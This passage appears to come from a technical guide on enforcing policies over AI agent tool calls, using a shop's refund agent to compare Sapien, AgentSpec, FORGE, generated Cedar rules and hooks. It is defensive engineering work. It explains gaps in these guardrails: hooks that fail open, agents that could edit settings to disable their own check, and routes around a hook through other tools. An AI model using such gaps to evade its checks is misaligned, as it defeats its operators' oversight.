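| `verify_customer`, right postcode | Allow | Checks can repeat |
| `issue_refund` | Allow | The latest check succeeded |

This pattern is slightly stricter than R4, because it allows no further identity checks after the first refund. It also blocks any tool it doesn't list.

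Variable binding stores results under a name so that a policy can compare a call with what the agent has found. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy can bind the list of invoices and allow a payment to Acme only for an amount on that list. Sometimes a call could belong to either of two tasks, such as the first inbox search when the agent has to forward one email and answer another. Sapien keeps both possibilities open and drops one when a later call doesn't fit it.

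Some tasks have steps that become known only as the agent works. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list", nobody can list the necessary calls before the agent opens the page. Sapien's first policy permits only the request for that page and leaves the rest as a deferred part. Once the page arrives, a language model writes a policy for the tasks on it, and Sapien replaces the deferred part with this policy. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence what the agent may do, but the user accepted that by asking the agent to do the tasks listed there.

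A policy can also use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the two texts, not the whole conversation. An instruction planted in the document might still cause a wrong answer, but the fixed parts of the policy would still limit the recipient and the number of emails.

Sapien normally has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. This makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user has authority over the account. At the shop, a policy generated from a customer's request to "refund order A-2210" could permit that refund even if the order belongs to someone else, so the shop should write one fixed policy itself. This would also avoid most of Sapien's delay. Its ordinary checks take less than a millisecond per step, but writing the policy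 took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every language-model check. They then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks in 32 applications, the attacks used tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of these attacks, and the list ruled out 32%.

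The agents often struggled to recover from a denial on the short tasks. They followed only 17 of 54 denied AgentDojo calls with an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Some policies were wrong because the language model had filled in data it had no access to. For example, one required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". A fixed policy that the shop has tested against its own records should have fewer such errors.

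### AgentSpec's triggers and responses

Sapien's patterns describe everything the agent may do. The rules that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose describe when to intervene. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @identity_first
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  !identity_verified
enforce
  stop
end
```

The shop's engineers write the condition `identity_verified` as a Python function. It can read the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, so it could also look for a successful identity check or add up refunds. But AgentSpec lacks the default deny of the Sapien pattern for R4, so an action runs if no rule applies to it.

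AgentSpec has four responses: stopping the task, asking the user to inspect the action, running a predefined action, and having the model reconsider. Stopping the task is harsh for R4, because the customer may only need to complete the identity check.

A rule can also run when the agent finishes its task. This helps enforce requirements to act later, such as confirming every refund by email. The rule could look for refunds without a confirmation and send the missing emails. It would not run if the chat crashed or never reached its end.

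Wang and colleagues tested the system on agents that write code, control a robot arm and drive a car. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the coding agent wrote in response to risky instructions, or 91% after excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. In the driving test, the car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. The researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar risks. The rules shown in the paper check only the current action or the state of the surroundings, so the experiments provide little evidence about rules that depend on earlier steps.

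*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) later used AgentSpec as a baseline with three default rules covering destructive deletion, uploads and access to system files. The paper studied other kinds of failure, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal. AgentSpec had access to the earlier steps in that test too, but this helps only if someone writes a rule that uses them.

### Tracing data for R5

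An order rule can approximate R5. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of blocking `send_email` after a call to `list_events`, so that private calendar details can't end up in an email. But if the shop blocked emails after every order lookup, its agent could never write to customers about their orders.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, a system first released as PCAS, which tracks the earlier events that could have influenced a tool call. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, and links each event to the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules over this graph in Datalog, a logic language from database research.

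Suppose `lookup_orders` accepts any order number. A customer named Ana asks for an email with her delivery address but mistypes her order number as A-2210, which belongs to Ben.

```
v1  Ana's message: "Please email me the address for A-2210"
 ↓
v2  call: lookup_orders("A-2210")
 ↓
v3  result: Ben's order, with Ben's address
 ↓
v4  model's output, containing Ben's address
 ↓
v5  proposed call: send_email to Ana
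```

The diagram shows only the links needed here. The shop could write R5 as these rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
About(e, c) :- OrderOf(e, c).
About(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), About(d, c).

Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), Recipient(a, p), About(a, c), c != p.

KnownRecipient(a) :- Recipient(a, _).
Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), About(a, _), not KnownRecipient(a).
```

`OrderOf` marks a result that contains a customer's order, and `Recipient` matches the email address with a customer account. The shop's software supplies both from its records. The second rule is recursive, meaning that it uses its own conclusions, so it can follow a chain of any length:

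| Step | What FORGE knows or derives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `v3` is about Ben | The order database names him as the owner |
| 2 | `v4` is about Ben | The model received `v3` before it produced `v4` |
| 3 | `v5` is about Ben | The proposed call comes from `v4` |
| 4 | Deny `v5` | The recipient is Ana, not Ben |

The last rule covers addresses that don't belong to any customer. Without it, an email to an outside attacker would have no `Recipient` fact, so the first denial rule would never apply.

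FORGE can't detect whether the model used Ben's address. It links each model output to every message the model received, so it would also deny an email to Ana that said only "We couldn't find your order". It would deny all later emails to Ana in the chat too, unless the shop restarted the model with a history that left out Ben's order. With one agent in one chat, the graph therefore does little more than a rule that blocks emails to Ana after a lookup has returned someone else's order. The graph is more useful when several agents have separate histories, because an agent that never received anything derived from Ben's order can still email Ana.

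A missing link is more dangerous than an extra one. If part of the shop's software passes order data to the model without recording it, FORGE may wrongly allow the email. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant event.

Palumbo and colleagues also measured how much legitimate work such caution prevents. On AgentDojo, they compared two policies with an agent that had no enforcement. The first policy blocked important actions whenever the conversation contained untrusted content. The second checked where individual arguments came from, so an email could still go to an address the user had supplied. In all three cases, they repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

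| | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Policy on the whole conversation | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Policy on individual arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The finer policy let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, with little difference in security. It wouldn't protect R5, though. Ana supplied her own address, so the policy's rule about destinations would allow the email with Ben's address in the body.

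Datalog can also handle counters. In a test with a coding agent, Palumbo and colleagues added up the size of all edits that hadn't passed a security scan and blocked further edits once the total exceeded 1,000 lines. R3 could use a similar sum, but FORGE has no built-in notion of time, so the shop would still have to work out which refunds were made today.

### What it costs to keep track of history

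The table compares the same agents without and with each system. The tests differ too much to rank the systems against each other.

| System and test | Unsafe outcomes | Legitimate tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out → 0% | 59% → 54% | About 1 ms per check |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | 100% of attacks possible → 5% to 7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 | 12–62 s → 66–144 s per task |
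| Sapien, Toolathlon | 100% of attacks possible → 35% | Within 4 points | 548 s → 679 s per task |
| FORGE, airline service | 93 forbidden calls stopped in 600 runs | 75% → 82% | 67 s → 71 s per run |
| FORGE, retail service | 153 forbidden calls stopped in 1,368 runs | 86% → 87% | 64 s → 64 s per run |
| FORGE, drug-safety research | 40 unapproved data requests → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59 s → 67 s per run |

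FORGE's violations fall to zero largely because it is built to deny calls that would break a policy. The customer-service results are more useful for judging how much enforcement interferes with the agent's work. In runs where FORGE denied a call, the agent still completed the task 77% of the time for the airline and 82% for the retailer. The checks themselves had a median latency below a millisecond, but the drug-safety agents took longer because they had to obtain approval and try again after each denial.

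*LEANGUARD* reports a similar pattern for five smaller models on customer-service tasks. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it. Task success went from 72.7% without the guardrail to 70.9% with it when denials included an explanation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Most of the burden is therefore engineering work, because someone has to define the facts, record the events and keep the rules in step with the tools. By Hong and colleagues' count, only five of 93 enforceable requirements needed such methods. One of the five simply blocked all other tools until the user had logged in.

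That count depends on what the check can read. Hong and colleagues found no airline requirement that needed temporal logic, but Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules for the same benchmark require the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. FORGE took the reservation's details from the result of that lookup. A check with direct access to the airline's database could read them at the time of cancellation and wouldn't need the history.

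The share of rules also doesn't measure how often agents break them. On the customer-service tasks, 411 of the 1,702 calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped came too early, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. Two rules stricter than the original policy accounted for 164 of the 411, but the other 247 still made up about 15% of all stopped calls. Ordinary task scores can miss such mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues examined the 1,368 retail runs without enforcement and found 17 in which the agent had used product tools before authentication, 13 of which had received full marks.

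Some jobs consist mainly of following a procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) separates requirements that a program can check from a call's arguments from those that depend on the conversation or on earlier results, and treats ordered workflows as a separate class. It argues that enforcing the workflow matters most for policies like the benchmark's telecom policy, which includes a 205-line technical-support manual. A pattern language suits such a manual better than dozens of separate flags.

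The shop's rules are much simpler. Its software can supply the total for R3 and the identity result for R4, and Cedar can do the comparisons. For R5, the argument checks on `lookup_orders` and `send_email` still take less work than tracking provenance, and they don't block Ana's later emails. Provenance tracking would be easier to justify for an agent that settles disputes between buyers and sellers, because it has to read both parties' records.

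## Translating written policy into executable rules

An engineer can write the shop's six rules as policies by hand, but a company with a long refund manual may want a language model to draft its policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates prose into Rego and concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the prose, not writing the code. A model may invent an entity, leave out a condition or write a valid policy that has the wrong meaning.

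### From a sentence to a rule

The translation takes six steps, shown here for R2:

1. **Split the text into atomic rules**, each with one condition and one consequence. R2 is already atomic, but a sentence that also capped refunds at $500 a day would become two rules.
2. **Tie each rule to real tools and fields.** "Refunds" means calls to `issue_refund`, "above $200" refers to `amount_usd`, and the manager's approval comes from the shop's records. A rule that no field can decide, such as R6, goes on a separate list.
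3. **Generate the policy or code.**
4. **Check it mechanically** for errors that a program can find without understanding the original sentence.
5. **Review it with someone who knows the policy**, using example calls as well as the rule.
6. **Keep the source sentence with the rule.**

In Cedar, the sentence can go in an annotation above the policy, which has no effect on the decision:

```
@id("R2")
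@source("Refunds above $200 need a manager.")
```

If Cedar denies a refund, the shop's software can look up the policy sentence that the denial is based on. If management raises the limit to $300, an engineer can find every rule that came from the old sentence. A policy sentence that has no rule may be a gap in the policy.

### What static analysis can find

Static analysis examines a policy without running the agent. It can find these mistakes in a translation of the shop's rules:

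| Defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A missing bracket | The policy doesn't load |
| Schema mismatch | The rule reads `amount`, but the field is `amount_usd` | The rule can't be evaluated |
| Impossible condition | The amount must be above 200 and below 100 | The rule never applies |
| Contradiction | One rule permits only approved refunds, and another forbids them | No refund can go through |
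| Deadlock | R4 blocks every tool until the identity check succeeds, including `verify_customer` | The check can never succeed |

AWS also offers automatic translation into Cedar, and uses the errors that Cedar's validator and solver find to correct the generated policies. When an engineer adds or changes a policy directly, the `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` setting, described in AWS's *Policy create and update*, runs the solver's checks on that policy together with all existing ones. The schema check runs regardless of the setting.

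The deadlock is harder to find, because the checker needs information about which tool can satisfy a condition. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a compiler with that information and measured how often such defects occur. A small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, read the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench five times each. It proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules, including duplicates. Static checks repaired or rejected 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped rules that too few readings supported, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

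Four of the retail candidates had the deadlock shown in the table, because they blocked the two tools that authenticate a customer until the customer was authenticated. Eight of the airline candidates relied on an argument that the tool didn't have, and five required the user's confirmation for tools that only look things up. To see what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues ran the compiler without them on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work.

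The problem persisted with a stronger frontier model, whose translation included a rule that blocked all 14 airline tools until the user had authenticated. Because the airline has no authentication tool, that rule alone would have blocked every call.

Some defects have the opposite effect and make a rule useless. In tests on AgentDojo, one condition looked for a field called `recipient`, but the email tool's field is called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the field names and, where possible, substitutes a broader condition. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, where the two versions of the policy differed only by this repair, successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 14%, because the broader condition changed the rule's meaning and blocked messages to anyone the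 user hadn't named.

Checking rules one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. Two rules can each pass the check, yet each can block the tool that the other requires. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and their software loaded it without reporting a problem.

### A valid rule with the wrong meaning

Suppose the model translates "above $200" as "$200 or more". The Cedar policy for R2 then differs from the correct one in a single operator:

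```
when { context.amount_usd >= 200 }
```

A refund of exactly $200 now needs a manager, although R2 lets the agent issue it. The syntax is correct, the field exists and has the right type, and the rule applies to some refunds but not others, so static analysis finds no error. A solver could show that this version differs from the correct one at exactly $200, but only if the shop already had the correct version.

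Generated tests may not catch the mistake either. If the model that misread the sentence also writes the test examples, it will probably list a $200 refund as a violation, and the incorrect rule will pass.

Another method is to translate each rule back into a sentence and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied this method to its own translations and found 26 of the 31 remaining errors. In the five it missed, the translation had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. "Refunds of $200 or more need a manager" is also close to R2, so a model or a tired reviewer could easily miss the difference.

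Yu and colleagues replay the compiled rules over recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task. They flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a given tool. This caught a serious mistake in a rule compiled from a telecom policy. The written instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule had passed every static check, and it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

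The replay is good at catching a backwards rule, but the mistake in R2 affects only refunds of exactly $200. Unless nearly all the shop's refunds were for that amount, the rule would stay far below the 90% threshold.

The simplest remedy is to ask management what should happen at $199, $200 and $201 before anyone looks at the generated rule, and then add the answers to the shop's test suite. If the English sentence had been "refunds from $200", the same questions would also settle an ambiguity that checking alone could not.

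### Four ways to build a translator

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline, developed by IBM researchers, that generates ordinary code for each tool. A model first finds the policy passages that apply to each tool and writes examples of calls that comply with them or violate them. A second stage turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function in Python, which it revises until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The guard can read the call's arguments, the conversation and the results of read-only tools.

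In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate written policy into the Cedar language. Their software derives a schema from the tool definitions, and Gemini 3 Pro writes policies from the agent's instructions and the policy document. Cedar's tools then check the policies for syntax errors, schema violations, conflicts and conditions that can never apply. A second model compares the policies with the original text, and Gemini revises them using the feedback from both checks.

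NOMOS gives its model less freedom. An engineer first writes a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the fare is basic economy", and the code that evaluates each one. The model can only link a policy sentence to one of these conditions and to the tools the sentence should restrict. For R2, the engineer would write the comparison with $200, so only the engineer could choose the wrong operator.

The fourth pipeline translates policy for an in-car assistant into rules that can specify actions the agent still has to take. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) have a model compile the policy during the first turn of a conversation and store the result for later use.

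| Pipeline | What the model produces | Automatic checks | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwerdling and colleagues | A guard function for each tool | Type checker, generated tests | Reviewing the extracted rules and examples (optional) |
| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar policies | Cedar's analysis, a second model | Auditing the policies and the code that supplies their facts |
| Yu and colleagues | Links between sentences, conditions and tools | Static checks, majority vote, replay | Writing the conditions |
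| Bouchekir and colleagues | Typed rules, some of them executable | Tool names and arguments | No review step before use |

### Rules that require another action

One in-car rule says that when the agent turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window more than 20% open. The compiler turns this into an instruction to read the window positions, find every value above 20, and require a call that closes each such window.

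Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The software holds the proposal and returns the two missing calls, one to close each of the first two windows, with the measurements that triggered them. It also simulates the effects of the proposed calls, so if the agent had also proposed opening all the windows to 50%, the software would have returned calls to close all four.

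Checking the agent's whole proposal before any of it runs can enforce some duties that an ordinary allow-or-deny check can't, because the software can require the agent to add a missing action. The shop could use this to require a confirmation email in the same proposal as a refund, though the email might still fail after the refund had gone through.

On 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, each attempted three times, the agent succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded all three times on 16 tasks (53.3%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the baseline. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2. The system has 25 other checks and a model that reviews uncertain findings, so these results don't isolate the benefit of translating the policy.

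Bouchekir and colleagues don't report how many rules the compiler translated correctly or how many it made executable. If the compiler can't validate the arguments of a required call, it makes the rule advisory. If no compiled rule covers a task, the checks flag nothing, and the system skips any check that crashes. In the published algorithm, the agent's final revision also goes ahead without another check. These choices keep a driver from getting stuck, but they wouldn't suit the shop's refund limits, where the layer should fail closed.

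### Coverage and accuracy

A translator can miss a relevant sentence or translate it incorrectly. Zwerdling and colleagues measured the two problems separately on an airline policy with 14 tools. Their best model, GPT-4o, found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools, and 88% of the passages it selected were right. Adding irrelevant policies to the document lowered the combined score from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on what they added and where. A long company manual is therefore likely to be harder to translate than the benchmark's short policy.

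The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand to check the guard code. The best model's code passed 82% of the tests on average when the model was given a correct list of policy passages for each tool, and 75% when it was given the automatically generated list. The code failed more often on permitted calls than on forbidden ones, largely because errors stopped a guard from finishing. Newer models would probably write better code, but the lower score with the generated list shows that mistakes in reading the policy carry over into the guards.

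The guards still raised the agent's success rate on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids. Zwerdling and colleagues didn't report results for the other 28 tasks, where false blocks would have been easier to see.

Yu and colleagues tested their rules on complete sets of airline and retail tasks. They measured violations with a separate set of rules, written by hand:

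| | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed on one attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in task completion is statistically significant. Many of the original violations were second changes made after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one confirmation is allowed to cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the gate still reduces them.

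Most of the remaining violations occurred because the compiler missed parts of the policy. It found candidate rules in only six of the eight airline sections and eight of the 12 retail sections. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two requirements it had never turned into rules, one limiting where a refund may go and the other barring customers from exchanging an item for the same item.

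The hand-written rules also contained mistakes. The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. Both the compiled rule and the hand-written one blocked cabin changes anyway, so comparing the two sets showed perfect agreement on the airline calls that the compiled rules refused. The researchers found the mistake only when another model reviewed refusals against the full policy and they checked its objections.

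### What the generated Cedar policy blocked

Mondl and colleagues evaluated their translation using the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had created. Hong's team had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the policy's 88 requirements. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar policies and counted a run as blocked if Cedar would have denied at least one call.

On benign tasks that the agent had performed with the 23 guardrails in place, Cedar would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to write to a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues attribute these blocks to violations of parts of the policy outside the 23 guardrails, and present them as evidence that the generated rules cover more of it than the guardrails do.

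The block rate isn't enough to establish wider coverage of the written policy, because it also counts false blocks. A policy that forbade every write would have blocked all 86 runs. Cedar also blocked 94% to 100% of the runs with writes in the other test conditions, on both benign and adversarial tasks. The study didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the Cedar policies, and nobody labelled the denied calls as violations or legitimate work.

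With Hong's own guardrails, the agent completed about 201 of the 300 benign tasks (67%). In the same condition, Cedar blocked 167 of 300 runs and left 133 untouched. If these were the same runs, at least about 68 successful runs contained a call that Cedar would have denied. Some of those calls may have broken the policy, since the benchmark scores the medical task, not things like whether the agent asked for confirmation.

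The paper lists how often each rule fired. The counts combine all the test conditions, and one call can trigger several rules, so they don't show exactly what blocked the 85 runs. They do show which rules were responsible for most denials:

| Rule | Denials | Source | What the Cedar rule denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient before writing | 416 | Written policy | Writes without a detected confirmation |
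| Confirm every write | 416 | Written policy | Writes without a detected confirmation |
| Stop on a tool error | 346 | Written policy | Any call after an error |
| Priority must be "stat" | 280 | Hong's server | Orders with any other stated priority |
| Retrieve the patient first | 175 | Hong's server | Writes for a patient not seen earlier in the run |
| No unauthorised backdating | 174 | Written policy | Records with a different date, unless the user asked for it |
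| No repeated failed write | 173 | Written policy | A write that matches an earlier failed one |
| Keep queries narrow | 139 | Written policy | Requests for more than 50 records |

The first two rules have identical counts because they test the same flag, which software sets when the agent has restated the patient's details and the user has confirmed them. If the software misses a confirmation, both rules deny a legitimate write. This may have happened in the runs with Hong's guardrails, because comments in the Cedar files describe a tool on Hong's server that already asks the user to reply "CONFIRM". If the agent never obtained a confirmation, the denials were correct.

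The Cedar rule for errors is stricter than the written policy it translates. The policy requires the agent to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule denies every tool call while the last result is an error, including a harmless lookup or a corrected version of the failed call. Hong and colleagues suggested that their agent did better with guardrails because it could read a refusal and try again. If the software treats such a refusal as a tool error, the Cedar rule would block that retry.

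The "stat" rule, which requires the highest urgency, isn't in the written policy. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy additional restrictions from Hong's server to make the comparison fair. The written policy forbids urgent orders unless the user asks for urgency. An agent placing a routine order would break the written policy by marking it "stat" and the "stat" rule by marking it "routine", so it could satisfy both only by leaving the priority out.

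The published files label 19 Cedar rules as coming from the written policy and 20 as coming from the server. The server's rules account for 917 of the 2,758 denials, about a third, so the block rate partly reflects restrictions that aren't in the policy document. The paper never states how many of the 88 requirements the 19 policy rules cover. One Cedar rule can cover several requirements, so the rule count alone doesn't show whether these rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written guardrails do.

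Only 85 of the 167 benign runs that Cedar blocked had a write, so it must have blocked 82 without one. This contradicts Mondl and colleagues' claim that Cedar can't block a run without a write because such runs only retrieve data. The limit of 50 records, for instance, applies to retrieval. The developers chose that number as their interpretation of "retrieve only what's needed", and a doctor might reasonably choose another.

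In a fair test, clinicians would label a sample of the denied calls to check whether the rules are right. The agent would then run live with the Cedar policies in place, to measure how many tasks it still completes and whether it can recover from a denial.

### The work that remains for people

Cedar's analysis covers the policies but not the software that supplies their facts. In the medical system, for example, a pattern search sets a flag for whether the user has confirmed an allergy check, and words such as "checked" or "none" can be enough to set it to true. A solver can prove that the policy requires the flag to be true, but a person still has to decide whether those words are good evidence that the user confirmed the check.

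Reviewers also need to look for missing rules, which are harder to notice than bad ones. Zwerdling and colleagues built a review screen that highlights the sentences linked to each tool and shows which parts of the document are uncovered. Their pipeline also lists separately the rules it can't check before a call, with an explanation for the reviewer. For the shop, R6 should appear on that list, so reviewers should expect it to be missing from the generated code.

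The reviewer should be able to correct the written policy as well as the code. According to comments in the medical Cedar files, an earlier rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for urgency, which contradicted the written policy. The error was in the rule that time, but sometimes the written policy itself needs correcting. If management discovers during the review that it wants a manager to approve refunds of exactly $200, it should change R2 in the prose file first and then regenerate the rule, so that the two still agree.

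The shop has only six rules, so writing the policies by hand will probably take less time than checking a generated version. The shop can still use a model to suggest edge cases, such as a refund of exactly $200 or an order without an owner, and let management decide what should happen in each.

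## Choosing where the check runs

A correct policy has no effect on a refund that takes a route around it, so the shop also has to decide where to put the enforcement point. There are five candidates between the model and the money:

```
model
 └─ agent software               1. hook
     ├─ gateway                  2. gateway policy
     │   └─ refund tool          3. check in the tool's code
     │       └─ payment service  4. limits on the credential
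     └─ shell command            5. operating system or sandbox
```

The support agent has no shell, so the last branch matters mainly for the engineers' coding agent.

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Arguments, the shop's records | Requests that reach the payment service without the tool | The tool's developers |
| Hook | Tool name, arguments, session | Effects of programs that an allowed call starts | Anyone who can edit the agent's settings, unless the organisation manages them |
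| Gateway | Arguments, the caller's identity token | Local tools and direct connections | Cloud administrators |
| Operating system | Programs, files, network connections | The meaning of a request to another service | The machine's administrator |
| Credential | Whatever the service checks when it receives a request | Misuse within the credential's permissions | The service's account administrator |

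### Inside the refund tool

The shop owns its refund tool, so it can put R1, R3 and R4 directly in front of the payment:

```python
def issue_refund(session, order_id, amount_usd):
    customer = session.verified_customer
    if customer is None:                                    # R4
        raise Denied("Verify the customer first.")
    with db.lock(customer):
        if db.owner(order_id) != customer:                  # R1
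            raise Denied("This customer has no such order.")
        if db.refunded_today(customer) + amount_usd > 500:  # R3
            raise Denied("Daily refund limit reached.")
        db.reserve(customer, amount_usd)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount_usd)
```

The model supplies only the last two arguments, and the shop's software supplies the session. The lock keeps R3's check and reservation in one step. A hook or gateway would need a separate reservation system to do this.

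The function also fails closed without any configuration. If the database is down, the lookup raises an error and the code never reaches the payment. A developer could undo this by catching the error and continuing.

The drawback is that each tool needs its own check. If the shop adds a tool for store credit, someone has to remember to include R3 there too. The tools can share one policy engine, so the shop writes each rule only once. The shop can't modify a tool that another company runs, so it would have to check calls to that tool before they reach it.

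### A refund through a hook

Before the refund tool runs for the $240 coffee machine, a hook in the format of Anthropic's *Hooks reference* would receive roughly this:

```json
{
  "session_id": "chat-881",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "mcp__shop__issue_refund",
  "tool_input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 },
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_07"
}
```

The hook has to find the remaining facts itself:

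1. The hook uses the session ID to look up the verified customer in the shop's records. It also retrieves the order's owner, the day's refunds and any approval.
2. It sends these facts to Cedar, which denies the refund under R2.
3. It opens a case for a manager and returns `deny` with the reason "Refunds above $200 need a manager."
4. The agent's software skips the refund tool and passes the reason to the model, which can then tell the customer.

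The full input also includes the path to a file containing the conversation, but Anthropic warns that this file can lag behind the chat. For R4, the hook should therefore read the shop's own log of identity checks.

Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks* points out that hooks can check local actions that never cross a network gateway, such as file edits. But hooks cover only the calls that the software passes to them. In Claude Code, a hook with the matcher `mcp__shop__.*` runs for all four shop tools, but a hook with `mcp__shop` would never run because that matcher selects none of them.

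Other products have larger gaps. OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, describes the Codex hook as a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hook also missed some shell calls and all web searches. Cursor, another coding agent, sometimes starts cloud sessions in a read-only environment, and Cursor's *Hooks* notes that no hooks run during those turns.

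Anyone who can edit a hook's settings file can remove the hook. Claude Code normally picks up such edits during a session, so an agent with write access to the file could disable its own check. An organisation can prevent this with managed hooks, which ordinary settings can't turn off. Codex skips any new or changed unmanaged hook until a person has reviewed and approved it. This stops a stranger's hook from running, but an engineer who edits a protective hook also disables it until someone approves the change.

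### When a hook crashes or times out

Most coding agents fail open by default:

| Software | Default if the hook crashes or times out | Setting that blocks the call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (script and HTTP hooks) | The call continues to the normal permission checks | `onFailure: "block"`, from version 2.1.295 |
| Cursor | The call runs | `failClosed: true` |
| Codex | The call runs | None in OpenAI's May 2026 documentation |

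*Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the Codex default. OpenAI's documentation describes a related case in which a hook returns an answer that Codex doesn't support. Codex then reports an error and continues the call. `ask` is one of the unsupported answers, so a hook written to request approval for a refund would let the refund through.

Timeouts matter most when a hook waits for a person's approval. In Claude Code, a script hook times out after 600 seconds by default. If the shop's manager hasn't answered by then and the refund tool is on the allow list, the $240 refund goes through without approval. In Anthropic's agent kit, a timeout in a callback function blocks the call instead. In either case, it's safer for the hook to deny the call immediately and for the shop's software to resubmit the refund once the manager approves it.

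A hook can also fail to block a call because it returns the wrong exit code. Programs usually report an error with code 1, but by default Claude Code and Cursor block the call only on code 2. A script that finds a violation and exits with 1 therefore lets the call continue, unless it also prints a valid denial in Claude Code's format.

The fail-closed settings can't protect against a script that returns "allow" when it hits an error. In *Hooks not firing*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user's hook blocked calls in manual tests but allowed them in real use. According to the thread, Cursor on Windows put an invisible character before the input, so the script couldn't read it and its error handler returned "allow". Cursor received a valid answer, so it had no failure to block.

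Failing closed can also interrupt work. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user describes losing the agent's shell, often for several minutes, because the editor couldn't start a fail-closed hook. For a coding agent that only formats files, failing open may be the better choice. For a hook that guards refunds, the shop should accept the interruptions and test the setting by temporarily removing the script and checking that the next call fails.

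### A refund through AgentCore Gateway

AgentCore Gateway's policy feature, which checks calls before they reach the tools, became generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and operations teams can change the rules without changing the agent's code. If the shop later builds a second agent with different software, the same policies can cover it.

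The agent's software sends the $240 refund as a web request, with the customer's identity token in a header and this content:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "1",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "Shop___issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 }
  }
}
```

The shop's interceptor adds the order's owner and any approval record to the request. The policy engine then evaluates the request and finds that R2 forbids it, so the gateway returns an error without contacting the refund tool.

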